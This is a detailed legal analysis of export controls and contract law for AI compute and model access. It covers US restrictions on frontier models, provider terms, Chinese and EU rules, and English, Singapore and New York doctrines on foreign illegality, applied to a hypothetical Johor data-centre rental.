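A developer that can identify its users might avoid such a broad shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but the bank in Paris would still have lost access.

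### The voluntary release framework

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

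OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 showed how such a review could affect customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that on 26 June the company offered the model only to about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Although OpenAI had received no export-control order, a foreign company outside the preview could not buy the model before the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

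Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public can use it. The government calls the process voluntary, but every developer saw what happened to Anthropic two weeks before OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model. He objects to the lack of published rules, which would let an administration favour its allies or demand changes to what a model may say.

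The administration says the framework is voluntary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the Anthropic order before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said BIS had based the order on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that an "is informed" letter did not need the review by other departments that licence applications receive. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

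Kessler's answer supports much of Conner's argument because it ties the voluntary process to the threat of a compulsory one. The voluntary process still differs from ordinary chip licensing, where a company knows which items need a licence and waits for a formal decision. A developer can legally release a frontier model without approval, but has to guess whether BIS would respond with a letter.

Foreign customers know even less. The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release the details. A customer in Singapore therefore cannot check for itself whether a new model has passed review and has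 to ask the developer.

### What providers' own terms forbid

Developers often exclude customers whom the law would allow them to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where customers may use their models, and neither has included China. American law does not generally forbid selling model access to a company in Shanghai, but a customer there would breach both developers' terms.

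Anthropic went further in September 2025 by restricting access based on who owns the customer. Its announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, excluded organisations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, no matter where the customer operates. Anthropic explained that Chinese companies had been using its models through subsidiaries in other countries. The customer in the running example is such a subsidiary, so Anthropic would not accept it even though Singapore is a supported country.

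Anthropic's ownership test differs from the BIS test for restricted-country companies, which depends on headquarters. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies own 30 and 25 percent of a Singapore start-up. Neither is its parent, so the start-up might not count as a restricted-country company when it rents chips. But together they own 55 percent, which is enough to exclude it under Anthropic's test. A compliance team that has cleared a customer for compute therefore has to check the customer's ownership again for model access.

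Other terms limit what an accepted customer may do. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms forbid customers to resell the service without approval, use it to build a competing product, or train competing models. OpenAI's terms similarly forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. A law firm can use Claude to draft contracts, but an AI developer that trains its own chatbot on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms, even if it pays for them. Whether a smaller model competes is less clear. A bank that uses Claude's answers to train a program that sorts customer emails might argue that the program replaces a clerk and doesn't compete with Claude, but it would be safer to ask for permission.

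When a customer breaks these terms, the provider will usually suspend or close the account, which it can do in minutes and without a court. It could also claim damages, but would normally have to prove a loss. If a company in an unsupported country gives a false address and pays $200,000 for access at the usual price, the provider has lost little or nothing. If the company uses the model's answers to train a rival, the loss could be much larger, but the provider would have to show which sales it lost because of the copying.

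Resale makes it harder for a developer and the end customer to sue each other. Suppose a Jakarta software company buys access from a developer and resells it to a hospital in Surabaya, whose only contract is with the software company. Under English law, someone outside a contract generally cannot sue on it. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 makes an exception if the contract gives the outsider that right or is meant to benefit them, but commercial contracts commonly exclude the Act. If the developer cuts off the Jakarta company, the hospital can probably claim only against that company. If the hospital trains a rival model on the answers, the developer may have no contractual claim against the hospital.

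Some cloud marketplaces avoid this gap by having customers accept the developer's terms directly, so a buyer should check which company it has contracted with. Even then, the buyer depends on both the developer and the cloud provider for the service. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic restored it on its own platforms first and promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. The wording of the parties' contract determines who bears the cost of such an interruption.

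### China's draft export list

A buyer that chooses a Chinese model may need to consider Chinese export controls. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

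Under the draft, a German carmaker could use a restricted Chinese model without a licence by sending prompts to the developer's servers in Hangzhou. The developer might need a licence to install an unpublished version for the carmaker on servers in Stuttgart. If the developer had already published the weights, the carmaker could download them and the exemption would apply.

China's draft therefore does not cover API access, the kind that the United States restricted in June. A Chinese developer can end an API customer's access later, but it cannot be sure of recovering a model it has installed abroad. By controlling installation but not API access, China could let its developers sell to foreigners while keeping their most valuable technology at home.

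The draft could also affect the running example, because the customer's Chinese parent may want to run its own unpublished model on the 300 chips in Johor. The parent would have to send the weights out of China, which could require a Chinese licence if the model contains a listed technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, so the parent may already have to register. Chinese requirements could therefore delay the deal even if it complies with the American chip rules.

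### The European Union's rules for foreign providers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers developers that supply models to the EU market, wherever they are established. The Act's recitals list APIs among the ways to place a general-purpose model on the market, alongside downloads and physical copies. An American developer that sells API access to a company in Berlin is therefore covered even if it has no office or server in Europe. The Act's coverage does not depend on whether access is an export, which is disputed in American law.

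Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The Act exempts openly licensed models with public weights from some of these duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

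The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its API, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be €300 million for a developer with turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with turnover of €200 million.

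The Act can also apply when neither the provider nor the user of an AI system is in Europe, if people in the Union use the system's output. For example, a recruitment firm in São Paulo might use an AI system to rank job applicants for an employer in Lisbon. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the main duties for such systems until December 2027.

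A developer can try to stay outside these rules by refusing European customers, but the duties may then pass to someone else. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company counts as the model's provider if it builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU after the developer has clearly excluded that market. A Polish software firm that ignored a "not for use in the EU" clause could breach its licence and also become responsible for documenting a model it did not train.

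Other countries also regulate incoming services. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and let the authorities have non-compliant foreign services blocked. A foreign developer that added China to its list of supported countries would still need to comply with Chinese law.

### Why providers can withdraw an API but not published weights

An API customer depends on the provider's servers for every answer, so once the provider disables the customer's account, the next request fails, wherever the customer is. This is why Anthropic could comply with the June order within hours.

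Downloaded weights work without the developer's servers, and anyone who has them can copy them, so the developer gains little by deleting the original file. Just Security adds that someone with the weights can remove a model's restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to develop a competitor. A government that wants to control weights therefore has to act before they are published. In the United States, the EAR generally do not cover technology and software after publication.

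Chinese developers used this difference to attract customers. The day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised it as available without borders. The model's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it with few conditions. According to National Law Review, Chinese models processed about 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter in mid-2026. OpenRouter routes requests to many different models, and its users can switch between them unusually easily, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the wider market.

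Downloading a model does not remove every legal risk. National Law Review warns that companies subject to American export controls can violate them in how they work with a Chinese model. If a customer uses an open model through someone else's API, the host can cut off access like any other provider.

The customer in the running example could download GLM-5.2 and run it in Johor. Neither Z.ai nor any government could then withdraw the model remotely, but the customer would still need the provider's chips to run it.

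## Deciding whether illegality defeats the contract

Suppose the customer in the running example exercises its whole option in January 2027. The provider switches on 33 of the 64 extra chips but refuses to supply the other 31, because they would take the customer over the 12 million threshold and the provider has no BIS licence. The customer asks the arbitrators in Singapore for damages. The provider can cite an American regulation, but English law governs the contract, and English judges generally enforce contracts governed by English law even if foreign law prohibits their performance.

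At October's market price of $5.86 an hour, 31 replacement chips would cost the customer about $777,000 a year more than it agreed to pay the provider. The customer could probably rent them lawfully, because BIS counts compute separately at each data centre. An unconnected operator with no other restricted-country tenants could supply 31 chips and stay well below the threshold.

No court appears to have published a decision on whether illegality defeats a contract for compute or model access, so lawyers have to reason from cases about jute, whisky, bank guarantees and oil traders. The recent cases mostly concern sanctions, not export controls.

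### Where the tribunal starts

The tribunal identifies the governing law and asks whether that law forbids performance. If it does not, the tribunal considers what effect the governing law gives to other countries' prohibitions. Lawyers call a breach of the governing law's own rules domestic illegality, and a breach of another country's rules foreign illegality. Either kind is only a defence. A party can use it to resist a claim but cannot sue to have the contract struck down (Hogan Lovells, *Illegally binding*, 2025).

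British sanctions on Russia provide a recent example of domestic illegality. In *UniCredit Bank GmbH, London Branch v Celestial Aviation Services Ltd*, a German bank owed money to Irish companies under letters of credit that secured aircraft leases to Russian airlines. The leases were lawful when made and had ended before the payments fell due. According to Quinn Emanuel's *UniCredit v Constitution and Celestial* (2026), the UK Supreme Court nevertheless held in March 2026 that the UK sanctions had suspended the bank's obligation to pay.

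UniCredit was acting through its London branch, but in the running example neither company is British and no chip is in Britain. Choosing English law does not extend British sanctions or export controls to Johor, so English law probably forbids nothing in this contract, and the provider has to rely on foreign illegality.

### Acts that are unlawful where they must happen

The main English rule comes from the Court of Appeal's *Ralli Brothers v. Compania Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), usually called Ralli Bros. In July 1918 an English firm chartered a Spanish steamship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona for £50 a ton. Half was payable in London when the ship sailed, and the rest in Barcelona. By the time the ship arrived, Spanish law had made it unlawful to pay more than 875 pesetas a ton in freight on jute, which was less than the agreed rate.

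The shipowners sued in England for the difference and lost. English law governed the contract and did not cap freight, but the judges would not order someone to do in Spain what Spanish law prohibited. They based their refusal on comity, the respect that one state's courts owe to another state's authority over its own territory. The owners could still keep the freight that Spanish law allowed.

Later judges have kept the rule narrow. It applies only if the contract necessarily requires an act in a place where that act is unlawful, not if a party would break the law somewhere else while preparing to perform. If a licence would make the act lawful, the party relying on the rule must show that it made reasonable efforts to get one, or that the authorities would have refused.

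In *Litasco v Banque El Amana* (2025), a Mauritanian bank had guaranteed a $1.8 million debt owed to an oil trader. The bank had no offices abroad, and court orders in Mauritania barred it from paying. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Limitations to Ralli Bros rule on illegality at place of performance* (2025) reports that the judge rejected the bank's illegality defence because payment was due in Switzerland, so anything the bank did in Mauritania was only preparation. She also held that the Ralli Bros rule covers foreign legislation and regulations but not foreign court orders, and that the bank could not rely on it because it had not tried to pay on time.

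It can be hard to decide where a party has to perform. *LLC Eurochem North-West-2 & Anor v Societe Generale SA & Ors* (High Court, 2025) concerned six bonds, worth more than €280 million, that Société Générale and ING had issued to a Russian company building a fertiliser plant. English law governed the bonds, which required the banks to pay on demand. The company demanded about €212 million in August 2022. By then the EU had sanctioned the founder of the company's corporate group and his wife, and the banks refused to pay.

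Mr Justice Bright found that payment would breach EU sanctions. The claimants replied that EU law was irrelevant, because a debtor must normally pay where its creditor is, and the company was in Russia. But ING's bond incorporated standard banking rules that made Milan the place of payment. Société Générale's bonds named no place of payment, but required the company to send its demands to Paris. The judge held that a bank ordinarily pays a bond of this kind where the beneficiary makes its demand, though he admitted that the law was "not wholly satisfactory". The banks had sought licences from the French and Italian authorities without success. He therefore held that the bonds were unenforceable under Ralli Bros. He accepted that the rule only suspends an obligation to pay, so a bank may have to pay later if the sanctions end.

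### Whether American law is the law of the place of performance

To supply the last 31 chips, the provider has to give the customer access to servers in Johor. It may do so from Singapore, but the contract does not require anyone to act in the United States. The place of performance is therefore Malaysia, and perhaps also Singapore.

The provider could argue that US law applies to American chips wherever they are, so a breach of it can take place in Johor. The High Court rejected a similar argument in *Alliance Petrochemical v Mazzagatti* (2025). A Singapore company sued two of its former executives, alleging that they had diverted its money. They replied that a US citizen controlled the company and was breaking US sanctions by trading in Iranian petrochemicals, so the court should not help the company recover anything. Hill Dickinson's *Non-payment due to sanctions* (2026) reports that the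 court struck out this defence because the executives had not alleged any breach inside the United States.

American law bound the US citizen in Mazzagatti wherever he was, and it binds anyone who supplies a covered chip, wherever the chip is. But conduct outside the United States does not count as taking place there just because American law covers it. Although Mazzagatti was a claim for wrongdoing, not breach of contract, the court applied the same territorial requirement to both kinds of claim. The court did not decide whether British public policy opposes America's unilateral sanctions on Iran. Travers Smith's *Foreign Illegality under the Spotlight* quotes the judge's view that deciding public policy in a new area would be "difficult and controversial".

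High Court decisions do not strictly bind other High Court judges, and a tribunal in Singapore could reason differently. Still, Ralli Bros probably does not excuse the provider for withholding the 31 chips. It would if Malaysia made unlicensed supply an offence under its own law. The Malaysian trade minister's advice that the American rule is in force does not create such an offence, because he was describing another country's law.

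The answer could also change if the contract required an act in America. Suppose it required engineers at a named company in California to configure every new server. If American law prohibited them from configuring the last 31 chips, the provider could argue that part of the performance was unlawful in the place where the contract required it. But if the provider had hired the Californian company for convenience, the engineers' work would only be preparation.

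Even then, the provider would need to have applied for a licence. BIS decides these applications case by case, so the provider could not safely assume a refusal. If it switched off the chips without applying, it might lose the defence even though American law supported its position.

### Paying in dollars

American law may also matter because the customer pays in dollars. An international dollar transfer usually passes through a US correspondent bank, which holds accounts for foreign banks and moves money between them. In *Beneathco v R.J. O'Brien* (2025), the High Court considered whether routing a payment through such a bank makes the United States a place of performance.

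R.J. O'Brien, a British broker, held about $16.5 million for Beneathco, an oil trader in Dubai. In January 2020 the United States sanctioned Beneathco for allegedly helping Iran's national oil company. Beneathco told the broker to convert the money into Emirati dirhams and send it to an account in the United Arab Emirates, but the broker refused. Beneathco sued in 2024 and then told the broker to pay a third company instead. The broker refused again.

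Malhotra (2026), in *High Court Finds UK Broker Did Not Breach Contract*, explains that the broker won because it had promised only to pay Beneathco itself, in dollars, and neither instruction asked for that. The judge's comments on Ralli Bros are therefore obiter, meaning they were unnecessary to the result and do not bind later courts. He said the rule would have suspended any obligation to pay, because the transfer would have required a US bank to break American law in the United States. The broker had not applied for a licence itself, but the judge thought the US Treasury's sanctions office would not have granted one in time for the first instruction and was highly unlikely to grant one for the second. He also concluded that the UK's blocking rule, which forbids compliance with certain American sanctions, did not change the result.

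The comments help a debtor less than they appear to. DLA Piper's *High Court holds that US sanctions are rarely an excuse* (2025) explains that the judge relied on the broker's holding the money on trust. The broker had to hand over that particular fund, which was in dollars at particular banks, and he found that it could not do so without the US banking system. If the broker had simply owed Beneathco $16.5 million, it would have had to find the money and get it to Dubai somehow, and any trouble with American banks would have been part of preparing to perform.

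The customer's rent in Johor is an ordinary debt. If a New York bank stops a transfer, the customer still owes the money and must find another way to pay it into the provider's account in Singapore. A US bank has no obvious reason to block rent payments for the first 300 chips, which need no licence under § 744.24. It might refuse a payment it knew was for unlicensed chips, because General Prohibition 10 covers financing. But a problem with the rent would ordinarily give the customer a defence to a claim for payment, and would not excuse the provider from supplying the chips.

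Using escrow could make the parties' case more like Beneathco. Suppose an escrow agent in Singapore held the first year's $7,884,000 on trust in a dollar account and had to release that fund to the provider. If American law prohibited the payment, and the agent could release the money only through a US bank, its obligation might be suspended. A contract that required payment into a New York account would raise a simpler argument, because part of the performance would have to take place there.

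### A shared plan to break another country's law

*Foster v Driscoll* (1929) concerns contracts that the parties make to break foreign law. While the United States banned alcohol, several people in Britain agreed to send 7,500 cases of whisky across the Atlantic, and later sued each other. The Court of Appeal held that an English contract is invalid if the parties' real object requires them to join in doing something in a friendly foreign country that its law forbids. It did not matter that they might have found a lawful way to deliver the whisky.

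This defence depends on what the parties intended when they made the contract, whereas Ralli Bros depends on what the contract requires them to do. The court's own test does not require that the parties chose English law to avoid the foreign prohibition, although Hogan Lovells describes *Foster v Driscoll* as also requiring this.

The companies in the running example had no plan of this kind, because they signed before the remote access rule existed. If they had signed in January 2027 for all 364 chips, knowing they needed a licence and never intending to get one, they would have planned to break an American rule in Malaysia. *Foster v Driscoll* would probably still not apply, because the unlawful act has to take place in the country whose law forbids it.

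A plan to deceive an American supplier would be different. Suppose the provider needs more servers, and the two companies agree that the provider will tell a manufacturer in California that all its tenants are Japanese. This would mean they intend an unlawful export from the United States. A tribunal would probably refuse to enforce their contract, even though the chips would end up in Johor and the customer would pay rent like any other tenant.

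### The wider public-policy defence in EuroChem

In EuroChem, the banks had a second argument in case the court decided that they had to pay in Russia. They said that a sufficiently serious breach of foreign law could make enforcing a contract contrary to English public policy, even where Ralli Bros did not apply. Mr Justice Bright agreed, citing the gravity of the sanctions' purpose, the severe punishments for breaking them and the UK's own sanctions with the same aim. But he had already decided for the banks under Ralli Bros, so later courts may treat this reasoning as obiter.

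Ostendorf (2025), in *Foreign illegality and English courts*, argues that the wider defence has no clear line of precedent and is hard to reconcile with Court of Appeal authority. Earlier judges had described *Ralli Bros* as a "narrow gateway", with *Foster v Driscoll* as the only accepted way around it. Nobody suggested that EuroChem and the banks had set out to commit a crime. Travers Smith asks how closely two countries' rules must match, and how severe a punishment must be, before a court refuses to enforce a contract.

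The provider would still want to use this defence because it does not depend on where the chips are. It could point out that the remote access rule has a national-security purpose and that wilful breaches of American export controls can lead to prison. The customer could answer that the UK appears to have no similar limit on renting out chips, that BIS's authority to regulate remote access is in dispute, and that the rule is only interim, so BIS could still change it.

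Comity also helps the provider less than it helped the banks. France and Italy were regulating what banks did in Paris and Milan, whereas BIS is trying to regulate what a Singapore company does in Malaysia. An English judge who refused to enforce the contract might be respecting American authority at the expense of Malaysia's. The provider would probably lose on this ground too, though less certainly than under Ralli Bros.

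### When English or Singapore law itself forbids the deal

Suppose instead that a London company owned the Johor data centre and a new British statute prohibited the company from supplying the last 31 chips without a licence. This would be domestic illegality, and the leading case is *Patel v Mirza* (2016). Mr Patel had paid Mr Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The information never arrived and Mr Mirza made no bets, but he kept the money. The UK Supreme Court ordered him to repay it.

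Under Patel, a court considers whether rejecting the claim would serve the purpose of the prohibition, how it would affect other public policies, and whether it would be a proportionate response. Relevant facts include how serious the breach was, how central it was to the contract, whether it was deliberate and whether one party was more to blame.

A claim for the 31 chips, or for damages for not supplying them, would almost certainly fail under this test. If the customer had paid a year's rent for them in advance, it could probably recover the $814,680. The London company would then not keep payment for chips it never supplied, and the statute would still have prevented the supply.

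Singapore's Court of Appeal declined to follow Patel in *Ochroid Trading v Chua Siok Lui* (2018), a dispute about loans that broke the country's moneylending law. If a statute prohibits a contract, Singapore judges do not weigh whether to enforce it. They apply a proportionality test to other contracts, such as one that is lawful on its face but made for an illegal purpose.

A party to a prohibited contract in Singapore may still recover what it paid, unless repayment would undermine the policy behind the prohibition. The lenders in *Ochroid* lost for that reason, because recovering the principal would have given them much of what the illegal loans had promised. A customer seeking a refund for chips it never received has a stronger claim, which Hogan Lovells expects English and Singapore courts generally to allow.

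The companies in the running example would gain little by choosing Singapore law instead of English law. The two countries use the same rules for foreign illegality, so the provider would still have to explain why an American prohibition should excuse it from performing in Malaysia.

### How New York law would treat the licence requirement

New York law would give the provider a much better argument. Parties to a contract worth at least $250,000 can generally choose New York law even if they have no connection with the state. Federal export controls are part of the law that New York courts apply, so an American prohibition would count as domestic illegality even though the chips are in Johor.

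A New York court would not order the provider to supply 31 chips without a required licence. The provider could also argue that the regulation had made performance impossible or impracticable, which would excuse it from paying damages, but it would have to show that it had not taken on the risk of a licence requirement. The customer could reply that the parties should have foreseen further controls, because they signed in June 2026, days after BIS published guidance on chip exports to Chinese-owned companies. A court might also ask why the provider had not applied for a licence.

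If the provider supplied the 31 chips anyway, it might have trouble collecting the rent. New York courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, but they make exceptions for less serious regulatory breaches. In *Rosasco Creameries v. Cohen* (1937), the state's highest court let an unlicensed milk dealer recover the price of milk it delivered. The statute did not say that unlicensed dealers lost the right to sue, and the court thought it disproportionate to let the buyer keep the milk for nothing. A provider that knowingly broke a national-security rule would find it harder to argue that losing $814,680 was disproportionate.

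### What a court in the EU would do

If the parties had chosen German law and the courts of Frankfurt, the judges would apply the Rome I Regulation, the EU's rules on which country's law governs a contract. Under Article 9, a court may always apply its own country's overriding mandatory rules, which are rules a state considers so important to its public interests that they apply whatever law the parties chose. Article 9(3) also allows the court to give effect to the overriding mandatory rules of the country where the contract must be or has been performed, if those rules make performance unlawful. In deciding whether to do so, the judges must consider the foreign rule's nature and purpose and the consequences of applying it or not.

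Article 9(3) closely resembles Ralli Bros, but it gives judges discretion that Ralli Bros does not. The result for the running example would probably be similar. Malaysian rules could qualify, but the remote access rule would not unless the contract required performance in the United States.

An EU court might still consider the American rule as a fact. In *Nikiforidis* (2016), a teacher at a Greek state school in Germany challenged a pay cut that Greece had imposed during its debt crisis. The EU's Court of Justice held that the German courts could not apply the Greek legislation as a legal rule, because the teacher worked in Germany. They could still take it into account as a fact if German law allowed.

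The Frankfurt judges could therefore consider what would happen to the provider if it ignored BIS. If BIS cut off the provider's chip supply and the provider could no longer run its business, the judges would decide whether German contract law excused it, suspended its obligation or required the parties to adjust the contract. Ostendorf argues that civil-law countries handle these problems more easily than England because they recognise temporary impossibility. The English doctrine of frustration can end a contract but cannot pause it.

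The Rome I Regulation also remains part of UK law after Brexit, and Ostendorf criticises EuroChem for not dealing with Article 9. The prevailing English view is that Ralli Bros is part of English contract law, not a rule for choosing between countries' laws, so Article 9 does not limit it. This matters to the arbitrators in Singapore because the parties chose English contract law, which on the prevailing view includes Ralli Bros. If the rule is instead an instruction to English courts about foreign law, the arbitrators have less reason to apply it, though Singapore's courts have adopted the same rule.

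### Contracts that become unlawful or need a licence

A contract that was lawful when the parties signed it does not automatically end when the law changes. In the running example, the provider can refuse to supply the last 31 chips, about 8.5 percent of the total, only if the relevant law excuses it, and it still has to supply the other 333. English courts treat a contract as frustrated, and therefore at an end, only if a later event makes performance impossible, unlawful or radically different from what the parties agreed. If Malaysia banned all supply of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, the provider would have a strong case that the whole contract was frustrated.

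Parties can lawfully sign a contract that needs a licence before obtaining one, as long as they do not intend to go ahead without it. If the licence is refused, the outcome depends on whether a party promised to obtain it or only to try. In *Peter Cassidy Seed v Osuustukkukauppa* (1957), a Finnish company sold ants' eggs for delivery as soon as it received an export licence, but never received one. The judge held that the company had promised to obtain the licence and had to pay damages. A compute provider that tells a customer the BIS licence is a formality could be liable for the same reason.

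The case is harder if an operator has rented 60 percent of its compute to a Chinese-owned customer since 2024 and BIS now says that the chips' exporter needed a licence all along. Even if BIS is right, *Foster v Driscoll* would probably not invalidate the rental, because neither company intended to break American law. If the contract was performed entirely in Malaysia, *Ralli Bros* would not excuse the customer from paying rent either.

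### Recovering money already paid

A refund is simplest if the customer has received nothing. If a customer paid $814,680 for 31 chips and the provider never switched them on, the customer has a good claim to the whole amount, even if the provider was right to withhold them. If the provider was wrong to withhold them, the customer can also claim damages for the cost of more expensive replacements.

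Partial performance complicates the calculation. Suppose a tribunal finds the original 300-chip contract invalid from the start, after the customer has paid $7,884,000 for the first year and used the chips for four months. If the tribunal allows a refund, it would normally deduct the value of the compute the customer received. Four months of use was worth $2,628,000 at the contract price of $3 per chip-hour, so the customer would recover $5,256,000. At the market price of $5.86, the same use was worth $5,133,360, and the refund would fall to $2,750,640. The provider would argue for the market price because the invalid contract cannot fix the price, and the customer would reply that it never agreed to pay more than $3.

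If the contract was valid but later frustrated, the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943 applies instead. The customer can recover money paid before the frustration, but the court may let the provider keep some of it to cover the expenses of performing the contract. The court may also order the customer to pay a just sum for any valuable benefit the customer received. A provider that had spent part of the advance on cooling equipment for this customer could therefore keep more than the four months' rent.

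## When obeying one state breaks another state's law

The provider in Johor may owe damages under English law if it withholds the last 31 chips. China also forbids companies to carry out certain foreign restrictions against Chinese businesses, so the customer's Chinese parent could sue there and Chinese ministries could punish the provider. Supplying the chips without a licence would avoid these risks but expose the provider to American penalties.

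### China's two laws of 2021

In January 2021, China adopted its first blocking rule, the Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures*. The rules cover foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from trading normally with a third country. They could cover an American measure that punishes a Chinese refinery for buying Iranian oil, but not a ban on American companies selling to that refinery. The ministry can issue a prohibition order forbidding compliance with the foreign measure. A Chinese company that loses money because someone disobeyed the order can sue for damages. The ministry can also warn or fine Chinese companies that disobey, but the rules set no such penalty for foreign ones.

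Five months later, the legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to implement, or help implement, "discriminatory restrictive measures" that a foreign state takes against Chinese citizens or organisations. Mondaq's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* notes that the ban applies wherever the organisation or individual is. Chinese courts have accepted claims under Article 12 without a prohibition order. The government can also place on a countermeasures list people who help make or carry out such measures. Under the law's official text, it can extend the countermeasures to their spouses and close relatives.

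### Decree No. 835

In April 2026 China added the Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (State Council Decree No. 835). The decree took effect when it was published on 13 April, as Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reported. Some law firms give the effective date as 7 April, which is when Premier Li Qiang signed the decree, according to a translation by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body.

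China's Ministry of Justice leads efforts to identify improper foreign measures. It considers whether a measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and companies. It can also weigh "other factors", which Reed Smith says leaves it substantial discretion. Companies can ask the ministry to examine a measure. If the ministry finds the measure improper, it may announce this publicly, and nobody may then carry out the measure or help others carry it out.

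The argument over the remote access rule would probably be about the connection with the United States. BIS could point to the American technology in the chips. The Chinese ministry could answer that the rule restricts what one Singapore company rents to another in Malaysia.

A prohibition order under the decree, unlike one under the 2021 rules, is addressed to a particular company or person. Officials can first summon a company that is carrying out an improper measure and tell it to stop. If the company disobeys a prohibition order, officials can exclude it from government procurement, restrict its trade and data transfers, stop its staff from entering or leaving China, and fine it. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office, explains that a company that has received no such order may face lawsuits but not these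 penalties. Prosecutors can bring charges if a violation is also a crime under Chinese law.

The decree also creates a Malicious Entity List for foreign organisations and individuals that promote improper measures or help implement them. China can freeze a listed company's assets in China, ban it from trading or investing there, and apply the same measures to companies that the listed company controls. CTILS expects the list to contain mainly politicians, think tanks and advisers, not commercial businesses. However, a data-centre operator that cuts off a customer because of an improper American rule is helping to implement that rule, so it cannot assume it will stay off the list.

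Article 14 lets Chinese citizens and organisations sue anyone who harms them by carrying out an improper foreign measure. They can ask a Chinese court for damages and an order to stop. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation* warns that even a foreign company with no operations in China could face a claim. But Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* points out that the decree does not settle whether a claimant must also satisfy the ordinary rules on jurisdiction, for example by showing that the defendant has assets in China.

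The provider could also answer an Article 14 claim by arguing that the 2021 blocking rules apply first. According to CTILS, Article 19 gives those rules priority for restrictions on trade between Chinese companies and third countries. The remote access rule seems to be such a restriction, since it limits what Chinese-owned companies can rent in places like Malaysia. A claimant under the 2021 rules needs a prohibition order from the Ministry of Commerce. Without one, the customer's parent would probably do better to rely on Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

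The parent would still have to show that the remote access rule is "discriminatory" and that the refusal harmed a Chinese organisation. The rule singles out companies by where they are headquartered, which helps the parent show discrimination. Harm is harder to show because the customer is a Singapore company, so the parent may need to prove a loss of its own.

### Companies sued for obeying foreign restrictions

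The first judgment under Article 12 also involved a Singapore company. In October 2022 a shipping line agreed to carry electronics from Shanghai to Panama for a Hong Kong company. After loading the goods, the carrier refused to issue a bill of lading, the document that entitles its holder to collect them, because it feared breaching American restrictions. China Justice Observer reports that the Shanghai Maritime Court ordered the carrier to issue one, but the carrier took the goods back to Shanghai.

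The court held that foreign sanctions did not excuse the carrier. It awarded the Hong Kong company the value of the goods, about RMB 4.99 million (roughly $700,000), plus interest, and neither side appealed. On 24 June 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published the case as a model for other courts.

The carrier's contract specified Singapore law. Stephenson Harwood's *Sanctions, export controls and other trade restrictions* (2026) explains that the court considered that Article 12 could still apply, as an overriding mandatory rule. The English-law clause in the running example would therefore give the provider little protection in a Chinese court.

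However, the Shanghai case was much more closely connected to China, because the carrier had loaded the goods there. The carrier may also have gone further than American law required. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the manufacturer was on the BIS Entity List, although other accounts describe the Hong Kong company as the sanctioned party. The Entity List restricts the supply of American items to listed companies, but does not generally forbid carrying those companies' products to Panama. The provider in Johor, by contrast, can point to a specific rule that requires a licence for the last 31 chips.

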